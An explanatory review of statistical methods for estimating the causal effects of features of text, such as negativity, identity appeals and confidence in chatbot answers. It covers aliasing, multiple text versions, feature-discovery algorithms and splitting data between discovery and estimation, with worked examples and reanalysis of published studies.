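Even the correct answer differs between the collections, although voters' reactions have not changed. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) defines the effect of a feature relative to a chosen distribution of the rest of the text. Negativity lowers turnout by 8 points over the whole unbalanced collection, by 6.5 points over the mix of topics in the negative advertisements, and by 9 points over the mix in the other advertisements. A campaign deciding whether to tone down its attacks needs the 6.5-point figure, while one deciding whether to turn its positive advertisements negative needs the 9-point figure.

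The −0.107 is still a correct estimate of the combined effect of negativity and all the other features that accompany it in this collection. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a social media company deciding which posts to recommend needs this kind of estimate, because it chooses between whole posts.

### Aliasing and the single pair of texts

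Most experiments with texts use only two short texts, which researchers write and which are meant to be identical apart from the feature being studied. Each group sees one of them. If another feature also differs between the texts, the two features are aliased, which means that no analysis of the results can separate their effects.

Fong and Grimmer's example is a 2016 experiment by Valenzuela and Michelson on whether appeals to ethnic or community identity increase turnout. The comparison text encouraged people to recycle. Only the text with the appeal asked people to vote and reminded them of the month of the election, so the reminder could have raised turnout even if the appeal had no effect. Researchers can easily code whether a text includes the reminder, but they cannot separate its effect from the appeal's when all of the treated texts include it and none of the others do.

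AI-generated text has the same problem. Lin and colleagues note that machine-written texts with factual errors may also contain inflammatory language, in which case a developer wouldn't know which to fix. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* warns that steering, which means intervening inside the model as it writes, is rarely "surgical" because strengthening one feature tends to disturb related ones.

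A pair of texts that differ in only one feature avoids aliasing but still gives only a local effect. In the example above, a researcher who writes a negative version of one policy advertisement, changing nothing else, will find that negativity reduces turnout by 11 points. A researcher who does the same with an advertisement about the candidate's character will find a reduction of 5 points. Each result is correct for its own pair, but neither is the average effect. The results would apply to other advertisements only if the effect of negativity didn't depend on the rest of the text.

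Fong and Grimmer examined how common these designs are by reviewing 51 articles with text-based treatments, published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Type of experiment | Articles | Possible aliasing | One text per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29 | 19 | 28 |
| Field | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| Conjoint (many attributes varied at random) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
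| Laboratory | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 51 | 29 | 47 |

All but one of the articles were about a feature of the texts, not the particular texts. Fong and Grimmer use "possible aliasing" where they judge that another feature could explain the result, so the 29 articles may still have reached the right conclusion. The table shows that nearly all of them drew general conclusions from one text per condition.

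The risk depends on how much a feature's effect varies from text to text. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, asked people in the UK to compare pairs of political arguments and choose the more persuasive one. They used 336 arguments, one for each of 14 rhetorical elements on each side of 12 issues. Appeals to authority did well on average and personal attacks did badly, but the differences between versions of the same element were much larger than the differences between elements. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments, and an experimenter who tested only one of these could easily have concluded that citing experts doesn't work. With only one version of each element per side of an issue, the study can't show how much of the variation comes from the wording and how much from the issue.

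Variation between texts also adds error that recruiting more readers doesn't reduce. Suppose that quirks of wording unrelated to confidence typically move the average response to a text by 4 points in either direction. A comparison of one confident text with one tentative text then has a typical error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, even with unlimited readers. With 100 texts on each side, the error would be about 0.6 points. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) explains that researchers run this risk whenever they use one output to represent everything a prompt might produce. An apparent difference between two prompts may only reflect chance variation between outputs.

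### Many versions of each message

Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to write many versions of each message. They tried it in December 2019, during the protests in Hong Kong over extradition to mainland China, and again in October 2020. Participants read a short argument for supporting the protesters, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the United States should help the protesters. The researchers tested whether mentioning a commitment the United States had made to Hong Kong in a 1992 law would increase support.

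Each text combined arguments drawn at random from seven kinds, including the commitment, the protesters' bravery and the security threat from China. Treated texts contained the commitment and one or two other arguments. The commitment had 100 versions, which varied the name of the law, the wording of the promise, how the text dated it, and whether it protected Hong Kong's freedom, autonomy or right to govern itself. With the versions of the other arguments, there were 555,660 possible texts. Each run had about 2,000 participants, so most participants probably read a text that nobody else saw.

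Mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.23 points in 2019 (standard error 1.74) and by 2.68 points in 2020 (standard error 1.23). None of the other six arguments had a detectable effect in either year. The difference between the two estimates is small enough to be due to chance.

In the 2019 run, every text with three arguments included the commitment, so the longest texts were all treated. The researchers fixed this flaw in 2020. Length probably doesn't explain the 2019 result, though. If longer texts were more persuasive, the other arguments should also have seemed to raise support, but their estimated effects that year averaged slightly below zero.

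Having many versions also lets researchers respond to an objection after collecting the data. Many of the texts mentioned dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, which might have reminded readers of the height of American power or made the commitment seem more important because it was long-standing. Fong and Grimmer later coded the texts for dates. Texts with a date were 24 percentage points more likely to include the commitment in 2019 and 22 points more likely in 2020.

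People whose text included a date also expressed more support, by 2.29 points in 2019 and 1.32 in 2020, but with standard errors of about 1.24, neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. Fong and Grimmer call the 2019 difference statistically significant, but it is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Adjusting for dates reduced the estimated effect of the commitment to 4.74 points in 2019 and 2.54 in 2020, so dates explain little of that effect. If Fong and Grimmer had used only one pair of texts, they would have needed a new experiment to learn how much dates mattered.

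Writing more versions doesn't remove a feature that all the versions share. If every confident answer leaves out the warnings, averaging over a hundred of them gives a precise estimate of the combined effect of confidence and missing warnings, not of confidence alone. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, therefore argues that the choice of texts matters more than their number, and that five to ten can be plenty if the researcher chooses them to rule out rival explanations. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warned that using too few texts can leave it unclear both what an experiment has varied and whether its result generalises.

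Simonsohn also recommends looking at the result for each text. He reanalysed an experiment with 20 pairs of stories about somebody's secret wrongdoing, which was intentional in one version and unintentional in the other. On average, participants thought it more acceptable to reveal intentional wrongdoing, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting to get him help rather than to punish him.

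Tierney and colleagues took another approach. They had participants write 343 arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, roughly half of which expressed intellectual humility, for instance by admitting uncertainty or considering the other side. Other participants edited these arguments to remove the humility, or to add it where it was absent, and keep everything else the same. A further 1,400 people rated the results, and the researchers compared each original with its own edits. Humility made arguments seem 0.57 points less aggressive on a five-point scale, but also 0.16 points less persuasive.

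Researchers using this design don't have to list the possible confounders, but the editors have to leave them unchanged, which is difficult. In the example Tierney and colleagues print, the edit changed a demand to pass gun control "immediately" into a suggestion to pass it "soon", and lengthened the text from 25 words to 38. The researchers discarded edits that moved readers' ratings of humility in the wrong direction, but that check wouldn't detect a change in urgency or length.

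### Is every confounder in the text?

Fong and Grimmer argue that researchers who study texts have an advantage over those who study, say, wages. An economist may have no record of workers' ambition, but a text contains all of its possible confounders, so a researcher who thinks of one can code it and adjust for it.

This is true only if people received nothing besides the text. Speech also has tone, pitch and speed, which a transcript mostly leaves out. To study the effects of vocal delivery in political speeches, Damann, Knox and Lucas used professional actors and audio-editing software to make nearly 1,000 recordings that varied in delivery.

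Even with written text, this advantage is limited because researchers can adjust only for confounders they think of. Fong and Grimmer thought of dates, but adjusting for dates doesn't remove bias from features nobody considered. They recommend starting with features that are common in the texts and likely to affect the outcome, since rare or unimportant ones cause little bias. This is sensible, but researchers still can't know when they have found every confounder. They can avoid listing features by adjusting for an embedding, a numerical summary of the whole text, but Lin and colleagues show that the summary can also leave out something that matters.

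Researchers can also adjust for too much. Fong and Grimmer warn against adjusting for consequences of the treatment, such as the tone of a negative advertisement. Attacking an opponent makes the advertisement's tone negative, so comparing only advertisements with the same tone would remove part of the effect of attacking. Deciding which features are consequences of the treatment is hard, even for them. In a study of Donald Trump's tweets, they adjust for positive sentiment, although a tweet that attacks somebody is bound to sound less positive.

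The researcher with 200 loan answers has to make the same distinction. If she regards caveats as a separate feature that confident answers happen to lack, she should adjust for them. If leaving out caveats is part of what she means by confidence, adjusting would remove some of the effect she wants to measure. She can't settle this from the data, so she has to define her treatment before she analyses them.

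### What readers infer from a text

Even if two texts differ by only one word, readers may draw different conclusions about things that neither text mentions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed this with 3,080 Americans who read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't, and participants then said whether they would support using military force against it.

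The researchers also asked what participants believed about the country's background, including its region, wealth, religion and alliances ten years earlier. Among participants given the basic description, the two groups' beliefs differed on every characteristic. People who had read about a democracy were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, this could have been because they thought it was an ally.

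Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways to prevent such inferences. Asking participants to think about the situation in the abstract made little difference. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on region or religion. A story in which chance determined the form of government worked best. In it, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survives and the country remains a democracy, or dies and the army seizes power. All three descriptions led to the same conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

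The story changes the treatment, because participants are now comparing a democracy that has survived an assassination attempt with a new military dictatorship. Readers can also draw inferences from chance events. In an experiment on subsidised childcare, a lottery for places reduced the differences in what people believed about the employer but did not remove them. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people who had won a place may have assumed that the firm offered many places.

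The inferences readers draw from a text are a separate problem from unmeasured treatments. Coding the text more thoroughly won't reveal them, although asking readers what they believe might. Whether they bias a result depends on the estimand. Suppose a chatbot's confident tone leads people to assume it has checked today's interest rates. If its developer wants to know how sounding confident affects borrowing, that assumption is part of the effect. But if a study is meant to measure how people respond to learning that a loan has an early repayment fee, the result could be biased because they may also take the fee as a sign of an expensive lender.

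## Methods that discover which features of a text matter

The researcher with 200 loan answers tested confidence because she happened to think of it. Her readers may have reacted more strongly to a mention of an early repayment fee, and her experiment could not have detected this. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, point out that researchers usually choose subjectively which features to test, so those features may have no effect, or may have one only in the texts written for the experiment.

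Researchers can seldom decide from theory alone which features of a text to measure. Egami and colleagues observe that they rarely know their codebook function before they have seen the texts. Even teams that code by hand usually read a sample first, draft rules and revise them as they go. A list of plausible features from the literature may not help much either. Much of the difference in persuasiveness among Blumenau and Lauderdale's political arguments came from something other than the rhetorical elements on their list.

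Discovery methods instead start with a collection of texts and readers' responses to them, and produce a codebook function that picks out features associated with those responses. Researchers then use texts they set aside beforehand to estimate the features' effects. The three methods below differ mainly in what they treat as a feature.

### Groups of words that occur together

*Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (Fong and Grimmer, 2016) introduced the supervised Indian Buffet Process. The name comes from picturing texts as diners who each take some of the dishes (the features) from a very long buffet. "Supervised" means the method uses readers' responses as well as the words in the texts.

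Topic models, the usual tool for sorting large collections of text, are a poor fit for this task because they divide each text into shares that add up to 100%. If a larger share of an answer is about fees, a smaller share must be about something else, and we can't tell which change affected the reader. The Indian Buffet Process instead gives each text a set of yes-or-no features, which can occur in any combination.

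Let Xᵢ be the word counts of text i, Yᵢ the reader's response, and zᵢₖ 1 if text i has feature k and 0 if not. Zᵢ is the list of all K values of zᵢₖ. The model has four core equations.

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| πₖ ~ Beta(α/K, 1) | Feature k occurs in a share πₖ of texts, and a larger α makes features more common |
| zᵢₖ ~ Bernoulli(πₖ) | Each text has or lacks each feature |
| Xᵢ ~ Normal(ZᵢA, σ²I) | Each feature raises or lowers the expected count of every word by an amount in the matrix A |
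| Yᵢ ~ Normal(Zᵢβ, 1/τ) | Each feature also raises or lowers the expected response, by an amount in β |

The same zᵢₖ appears in the equation for the words and the equation for the response. The algorithm therefore tends to select features that help explain both, and to leave out groups of words that often occur together but do not affect readers' responses.

The researcher observes only the words and the responses, so the algorithm has to estimate everything else. It starts from a guess and updates each part in turn until the estimates settle. It calculates the probability that a text has a feature by adding up scores for how common the feature is, how well the words fit it and how well the response fits it. If these scores are −1, +2 and +0.5, the total is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%.

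When the researcher applies the result to new texts, the algorithm leaves out the evidence from the reader's response. In this example, the total falls to 1 and the probability to 73%. Without this step, an answer could count as having the feature partly because its reader borrowed less, which would make the estimated effect on borrowing circular.

The output is a list of words for each feature, which a person has to read and label. The features depend on K, α, σ² and the random starting guess, so researchers run the algorithm many times and choose which output to use. Fong and Grimmer rank the runs by whether a feature's top ten words occur together in texts that have the feature and not in the others. But in the software manual, *Discovering Latent Treatments in Text Corpora and Estimating Their Causal Effects*, Fong (2019) uses this ranking only to narrow down the runs, and advises users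 to pick the one with the most interesting features.

The manual fairly compares this to choosing which hypotheses to test. As a result, two teams could get different features from the same texts, and a feature's absence from the final list is not evidence that it doesn't matter.

Fong and Grimmer first tried the method on 1,246 anonymised Wikipedia biographies of candidates for the US Congress. They randomly assigned the biographies to 1,886 people, who rated the candidates from 0 to 100. Of the ten features they discovered, two described military service and raised ratings by 3.2 and 4.0 points. A legal background lowered ratings by 2.3 points and a political one by about the same amount.

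At the time, Fong and Grimmer argued that randomly assigning the texts was enough to identify these effects. Their proof assumed that the discovered features captured everything in a biography that readers respond to. Their 2023 paper dropped this assumption and added the condition about unmeasured treatments. The legal feature shows why the condition was necessary. One of its top ten terms is "body president", presumably from "student body president", so some of the apparent penalty for lawyers may be a penalty for people who went into student politics.

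### Trump's tweets and consumers' complaints

In 2023, Fong and Grimmer applied the method to Donald Trump's tweets from February to October 2017. The polling company YouGov had asked people to rate each tweet from "Great" to "Terrible" and combined the ratings by party on a scale from −200 to 200. The researchers ran the algorithm 45 times on two-thirds of the tweets, chose one run by hand, and estimated effects on the remaining tweets. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating.

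| Feature | Some characteristic words | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the media or Hillary Clinton | fake, news, cnn | −45.2 | −31.8 | −18.9 |
| The economy and an Alabama Senate race | cuts, tax, strange | +10.6 | +10.9 | +16.5 |
| Repealing Obamacare | obamacare, repeal, senators | −35.9 | −25.7 | −10.3 |
| National anthem protests and other symbolic topics | flotus, anthem, prayers | +18.1 | +22.7 | +16.9 |
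| Foreign policy and the stock market | minister, korea, stock | +34.1 | +18.8 | +7.8 |

Each feature moved all three groups in the same direction, and twelve of the fifteen effects are statistically distinguishable from zero. Fong and Grimmer were most surprised that Republicans reacted negatively to the attacks on the media. They suggest that Republicans liked Trump as a conventional Republican and saw his idiosyncrasies as liabilities.

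The figures don't fully support that claim. A tweet with none of the five features had a predicted rating of 98.5 among Republicans, and one that attacked the media would still get about 80, so Republicans still liked these tweets, though less than others. Many participants had probably seen the tweets in the news before rating them, so the ratings partly reflect the coverage.

Fong and Grimmer used a dictionary of positive and negative words to check whether the attacks did badly only because they sounded negative. They found that tweets with the attack feature were 27 percentage points less likely to be positive. Adjusting for sentiment reduced the effect of attacks to −33.8 among Democrats, −27.3 among Independents and −15.3 among Republicans, but most of the effect remained.

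The Democrats' figure of −45.2 is probably a misprint. Leaving sentiment out of a linear regression should shift the estimate by the effect of sentiment multiplied by the 27-point gap. For Republicans that is 13.5 × 0.27, or 3.6 points, which matches the difference between −15.3 and −18.9. For Democrats it is 23.7 × 0.27, or 6.4 points, which would make the unadjusted effect −40.2. The conclusion would still hold, but sentiment would account for about a sixth of the effect among Democrats instead of a quarter.

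The labels are a bigger problem than the misprint. Fong and Grimmer conclude that the supposedly divisive anthem controversy was comparatively popular with everybody. But the words that define this feature also include "melania", "prayers" and "bless". Democrats may have disliked the tweets about the anthem and liked those offering condolences, and the feature's average would not show it. Coding the anthem tweets separately by hand would be an easy check.

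Egami and colleagues used the same method on 113,424 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that passes consumers' complaints on to companies and records whether they respond in time. Because they had so many texts, they needed only 10% to discover features and could use the other 90% to estimate effects.

| Label | Some characteristic words | Timely response |
|---|---|---|
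| Mortgage | mortgage, loan, foreclosure | More likely |
| Credit score | credit_report, disputed, reporting | More likely |
| Credit card | account, balance, card | More likely |
| Narrative | called, told, hung | Less likely |
| Detailed | xxxx, letter, documents | Less likely |

Egami and colleagues suggest that companies can settle complaints about standard products by looking up the relevant policy, whereas complaints with a long story or many documents need individual attention. This is plausible, but they did not randomise the complaints. They acknowledge that people who write certain kinds of complaint may also be less able to pursue them, or may belong to groups that companies treat worse, but argue that many of the effects are too large for such differences to explain fully.

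Large effects are less reassuring if the confounder is the company. Somebody who writes about a mortgage is probably complaining about a bank with a department for handling complaints, while somebody who writes "called", "told" and "hung" may well be complaining about a debt collector. If debt collectors are slow to answer everyone, consumers wouldn't get a faster reply by leaving out the phone calls. Adjusting for the company would be a natural next step.

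### Short phrases

The Indian Buffet Process uses word counts, which don't capture word order, so it can't distinguish "you owe them" from "they owe you". Ayers and colleagues instead look for influential phrases with a convolutional neural network, which passes small pattern detectors over the text.

A language model first turns each token in a text (a word or part of a word) into an embedding that reflects its context. The network then slides a window of, say, five tokens along the text. At each position, a filter computes a = s(W·p + b), where p contains the embeddings of the five tokens, W and b are learned numbers, and s maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A high value means the phrase resembles the pattern the filter has learned.

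For each filter, the network keeps only the text's highest value, which measures how closely the best-matching phrase fits the filter's pattern. A final layer predicts the response from a weighted sum of these values. Training adjusts the filters and weights to improve the prediction, with a penalty when two filters react to the same phrases. The penalty encourages the network to find different patterns instead of many copies of the best one.

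A researcher interprets a filter by reading the phrases with the highest values and naming them. Researchers also choose the final network, balancing its accuracy against its number of distinct, usable filters. They can then use each text's filter values as its features and estimate the effects of those features by regression on the test set.

The first test used an outcome with a known cause. Ayers and colleagues ran 28,386 posts about COVID from the Chinese social network Weibo through Baidu's automated content filter. The filter gives a post a censorship probability of 1 only if it contains a blacklisted phrase, and it reports that phrase. The neural network predicted the filter's decisions with 87% accuracy, and its top phrases identified five commonly blacklisted phrases. A simpler model based on single words and short word sequences identified three, and the features from the Indian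 Buffet Process didn't clearly match any of the most common blacklisted phrases.

This is strong evidence that the network can find influential phrases when phrases affect the outcome. The test was favourable, though, because nothing else affected the outcome and a program took the place of a human reader.

Even here, a filter's top phrases could mislead the researcher naming it. The top phrases for the most important filter all mention the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but the phrase on the blacklist was "Wuhan virus". In Chinese, the institute's name begins with the characters for "Wuhan virus", so posts about the institute triggered the rule. A researcher without the blacklist could reasonably have concluded that the censors were protecting the institute.

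The second test returned to the financial complaints, where nobody knows the true causes. Timely responses were so common that Ayers and colleagues used a subsample with 5,136 timely responses and 1,712 late ones. The network's accuracy was 76%, compared with 75% for always predicting a timely response. The network's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.33.

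The network found patterns that a list of topics would miss. One filter detected infinitive verbs in descriptions of a disputed action ("to question or challenge their") and another detected contractions. Complaints with the infinitives were more likely to get a timely response. Contractions seemed to have the opposite effect, but the confidence interval included zero. The filter for credit disputes had one of the largest positive weights in the network, yet its estimated effect on the test set was 0.01, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10. So a pattern can be important to the network's predictions without having a detectable effect of its own.

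### The feature with the largest effect

The Indian Buffet Process and the convolutional network each produce a list of features. Wibisono and Wang instead look for the single feature of a text that has the largest effect on the outcome, which they call the maximally influential feature.

These methods take as input an embedding of each text, its context and the outcome. A candidate feature is a function f that gives each text a score. For formality, the score could be the proportion of people who would call the text formal. Turning the feature on means sampling texts with probability proportional to f, and turning it off means sampling them with probability proportional to 1 − f. Both samples contain only existing texts, so researchers don't have to imagine a perfectly formal version of each one.

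The scores must lie between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. This overlap limit stops the calculation from dividing by numbers close to zero, but it can't create comparisons that are missing from the data. If every answer about early repayment is equally formal, the method draws the same answers whether formality is turned on or off, so the estimated effect for that topic is zero.

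The algorithm searches for the f that maximises

E[f × (Y − m)],

where Y is the outcome and m is the average outcome of texts with the same content in the same context. Suppose four chatbot answers recommend the same loan in different styles, and their readers save £100, £80, £40 and £20 in interest. The average m is £60.

| Answer | Saving, Y | Y − m | Best score, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | +£40 | 0.9 |
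| B | £80 | +£20 | 0.9 |
| C | £40 | −£20 | 0.1 |
| D | £20 | −£40 | 0.1 |

The average of f × (Y − m) is £12, and no other scores between 0.1 and 0.9 give a higher average. Readers save an average of £84 with the feature on and £36 with it off, a difference of £48. The objective equals this difference multiplied by the variance of the on-off label, which here is 0.5 × 0.5. Multiplying by the variance stops the search from choosing a feature that occurs in only a few texts. Researchers can also fix the average score in advance to make the algorithm look for a narrower or broader feature.

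The example also shows that, without further restrictions, the best feature is simply "being a text that did better than expected". The feature becomes informative only if f has to be a fairly simple function of the embedding and somebody can name what the high-scoring texts have in common. If brevity and directness both help readers, the best score will probably mix the two, and a researcher who labels it "directness" will attribute the effect of both to directness. Wibisono and Wang warn that if other properties change along with the feature, the estimate reflects their combined effect.

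### Separating style from content

The most influential feature may also be one that the writer can't change. In Wibisono and Wang's example, a lecturer who wants to attract students to a statistics course can't turn it into a chemistry course. Wibisono and Wang therefore split each embedding into content, which has to stay the same, and style, which the writer may change, and search only the style part.

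The model learns to separate content from style by training on pairs of texts. Texts with the same content should get similar content embeddings, texts with the same style should get similar style embeddings, and the two embeddings together should be enough to reconstruct the original text. The researcher decides what counts as content and what counts as style. For example, sentiment might be style in a restaurant review but content in financial advice, where changing it would change the advice.

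Keeping content out of the style part is hard. Wibisono and Wang tested two existing style embeddings on simple sentences that praised or criticised food or drink. Style embeddings shouldn't contain a sentence's topic, but a classifier using them could tell food from drink with 97% and 96% accuracy. With Wibisono and Wang's own method, accuracy fell to 52%, about chance, while the style part still showed whether the sentence was positive.

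The method worked less well on realistic text. On 20,000 news headlines, the style part mostly captured grammatical structure instead of the broader choices a writer makes. Rewriting restaurant reviews in a new style usually preserved the dish and the verdict, but some rewrites had errors in grammar or meaning.

The search for the feature itself worked well in tests with simulated outcomes. In one test, Wibisono and Wang used real online comments and generated an outcome that depended on each comment's formality. On new comments, the feature they found scored 1.4, compared with 2.0 for perfect knowledge of formality and 0.24 for the best split by topic. The topic split was bound to score poorly because the researchers had made formality the cause, and formality varies within topics.

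In another test, formality helped comments in threads where people wanted advice and hurt them in casual threads, and the method recovered the direction of both effects. Wibisono and Wang also moved comments' embeddings towards higher scores and converted them back into text, and a separate classifier rated the new versions as more formal. These tests show that the algorithm can find a single strong cause. No readers responded to any of the texts, so the tests don't show how well the algorithm would work on noisy human responses to several features at once.

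### Comparing the methods

| | Indian Buffet Process | Convolutional network | Maximally influential feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a feature | Words that occur in the same texts | Similar short phrases, including grammatical patterns | Any pattern in the embedding that goes with better outcomes |
| Where people's judgement enters | Number of features, choice of run, labels | Settings, choice of network, labels | Line between style and content, breadth of the feature, label |
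| Whether a writer can change the feature | Often not, because it tends to be a topic | Sometimes, as with contractions | Yes, if the separation of style from content works |

The last row matters most to a developer who wants to improve a chatbot's answers, because learning that people react badly to answers about debt doesn't help much if users keep asking about debt.

All three methods rely on somebody to name what the algorithm has found. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a partial safeguard that Modarressi and colleagues use for the related problem of discovering how a treatment changes what people write. A language model proposes a few readable themes, and the researchers compare the themes' predictive accuracy with that of an unrestricted model. A similar comparison for features of a treatment would show how much of the predictable variation in readers'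 responses the named features leave out, but not whether those features cause the responses.

The most serious limitation of these methods is that they may report a feature that has no effect itself but often occurs alongside one that does. Suppose that warnings about interest reduce borrowing by £500 and that the term "APR" has no effect. Half of a chatbot's answers contain a warning, and "APR" appears in 80% of the answers with a warning and 20% of those without. People whose answer contains "APR" will then borrow £300 less on average than the others, since 80% of them got a warning, compared with 20% of the others. A discovery method could easily report "APR" as the influential feature, especially if the warnings vary in wording and "APR" doesn't, even though adding the term to every answer wouldn't reduce borrowing.

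Neither new data nor another method would reveal the mistake. New answers from the same chatbot would show the same £300 difference. On the financial complaints, the convolutional network and the Indian Buffet Process gave the same result, with fewer timely responses to complaints about debt collection and more to complaints about banking. But both results came from the same kind of unrandomised data, so they could share the same bias.

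Ayers and colleagues therefore recommend using discovery mainly to decide what to test next. If dates seem influential, researchers can write pairs of texts that differ only in whether they include a date and assign them at random. This would expose "APR" immediately if the writers could add the term without changing anything else.

### Discovery in AI-written text

The applications above used text written by politicians, Wikipedia editors, consumers and social media users. Most of the evidence that discovery methods can find what changes people's beliefs or decisions comes from human-written text, and much less is known about AI-written messages.

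The closest work on AI outputs examines which answers people prefer. Companies collect people's choices between answers to train their models, often without knowing which features people are rewarding. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identifies these features using sparse autoencoders, which break an embedding down into features that people can understand. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that just five to ten concepts accounted for much of the pattern of preferences in each of six datasets. One concept was whether an answer had several paragraphs with headers.

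One worrying preference was that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples and reported a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance. So a developer can act on a discovered feature without proving that it caused the votes, because the aim here was to stop rewarding toxic answers, whatever the reason people chose them.

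People can prefer an answer without being changed by it. Amina might vote for the answer with headers but borrow the same amount after reading either one. Correlated features are also a problem in these comparisons, since answers with headers may be longer and more thorough.

In *AutoPersuade*, Saenger, Hinck and colleagues (2024) collected arguments for veganism and people's ratings of their persuasiveness, then developed a topic model to find which features affected the ratings. They used the model to predict how persuasive new arguments would be and checked the predictions in further studies with people. This shows that discovering features can help to design new messages as well as explain existing ones, though ratings of persuasiveness don't measure whether people change what they eat.

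To study advice like Amina's, researchers would need many AI-written answers that differ enough from one another, random assignment of users to those answers, and a record of what the users then did. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) explains that these methods can find only features that already occur in the collection, and that they give researchers little chance to explore new combinations of features. If a chatbot ends every answer by suggesting a financial adviser, researchers cannot learn the effect of that suggestion by analysing its answers. They can instruct a model to write more varied answers, but fine-grained features of generated text are hard to control.

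## Splitting the sample between discovery and estimation

Discovery methods choose features using readers' responses. If a researcher then uses the same responses to estimate those features' effects, the estimates can be misleading even in a perfectly randomised experiment. Egami and colleagues give two reasons. The quantity she is estimating depends on who happened to receive which treatment, and a search through many possible codings will turn up patterns that are only noise. To address both problems, they randomly divide the data into a training set for discovering features and a test set for estimating effects.

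Their argument also covers experiments in which text is the outcome. For example, a researcher might randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and then ask everyone to explain their borrowing decision in their own words. The codebook function sorts these explanations into categories, such as "worried about interest". The ATE for a category is the share of explanations that would fall into it if everyone used the chatbot, minus the share if no one did.

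### An estimand that shifts with the randomisation

Egami and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an imaginary experiment on four people, each of whom writes about one political topic.

| Person | Topic if treated | Topic if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| 3 | Polarisation | Immigration |
| 4 | Polarisation | Immigration |

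The researcher treats two of the four people, reads what everyone writes, and creates a category for each topic that comes up. There are six ways to choose the two. The last column below follows from the potential outcomes above.

| People treated | Categories discovered | Estimated effect on writing about morals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Morals, immigration | +100 points |
| One of 1 and 2, one of 3 and 4 (four ways) | All four topics | +50 points |
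| 3 and 4 | Taxes, polarisation | No estimate, because the category doesn't exist |

The true effect is +50 percentage points, since half of these people write about morals if treated and none do if untreated. If the researcher had decided in advance to code for morals, the last row would give an estimate of 0, and the six estimates would average 50. If she discovers the categories from the data instead, the last row gives no estimate, and the other five average 60. Bias is the difference between an estimator's average over all randomisations and the quantity it is meant to estimate, so it has no clear meaning when that quantity exists in only some randomisations.

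Discovery also creates interference between people who never meet. How the researcher codes person 1's text can depend on whether person 3 received the treatment, because person 3's text helped define the categories. This also happens when text is the treatment, since the features an algorithm finds depend on which reader got which text.

With thousands of participants, all four topics would come up every time, so this extreme version of the problem would disappear. But a topic model or a human coder would still draw the boundaries between categories a little differently after each randomisation. Researchers could avoid this by fixing the categories before reading anything, but they might miss whatever they didn't anticipate. They could also assume that every randomisation would have led them to the same codebook, which is hard to justify.

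### Noise that looks like a finding

Suppose the researcher with 200 loan answers codes them for 40 features, none of which affects borrowing, and tests each one at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

On average she will find two. The most extreme of the 40 estimates will typically be about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which would look convincing if she reported it alone.

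A researcher who knew she had run exactly 40 tests could correct for them, for instance by requiring a p-value below 0.05/40. But researchers seldom have such a count after discovery. Even an honest researcher who reads texts, drops the dull codings and redefines the promising ones may have considered hundreds of possibilities without formally testing them. Egami and colleagues point out that texts allow far more codings than most data do, and that people readily find a justification for a pattern after seeing it. Reading more texts to check that a feature is coherent won't help much, because a coherent feature can still be associated with the outcome by chance.

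A test set solves this. If she picks one feature from the training set and tests it once on new data, the chance of a false positive is 5%, whether she considered 40 codings or 4,000. If she takes five null features to the test set, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. She therefore still needs to correct for multiple tests, but only for those five.

### The five steps

Egami and colleagues recommend the following procedure.

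1. Split the data at random. Half and half is the default, but a larger training set allows a more complicated codebook and a larger test set gives more precise effects.
2. Discover a codebook function in the training set, refitting and revising it as often as necessary. It should be possible to interpret, relevant to the research question, faithful to its labels and practical to apply.
3. Validate the codebook in the training set by reading texts and checking that the labels describe them. Then fix the labels, some example texts and the plan for the analysis.
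4. Apply the codebook to the test set and estimate the effects.
5. Check whether the codebook fits the test texts about as well as it fitted the training texts, without changing it.

Step 4 uses ordinary statistics on the test set. When text is the outcome, the estimate is the mean of g(Yᵢ) among treated people minus the mean among untreated people. When text is the treatment, the estimate is the difference in mean outcomes between people whose texts have the feature and people whose texts don't. Because g doesn't depend on the test set, the estimand stays the same however the test set's randomisation turns out. The training set serves as a pilot study in which researchers work out what to measure.

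Most importantly, researchers should use the test set only once, and only for estimation. If they look at the results, adjust the codebook and estimate again, both problems return. They shouldn't look at the test set even for routine preparation, such as deciding which rare words to delete. Egami and colleagues suggest that a survey company or another third party could hold the test data, so that readers don't have to trust the researchers to follow this rule.

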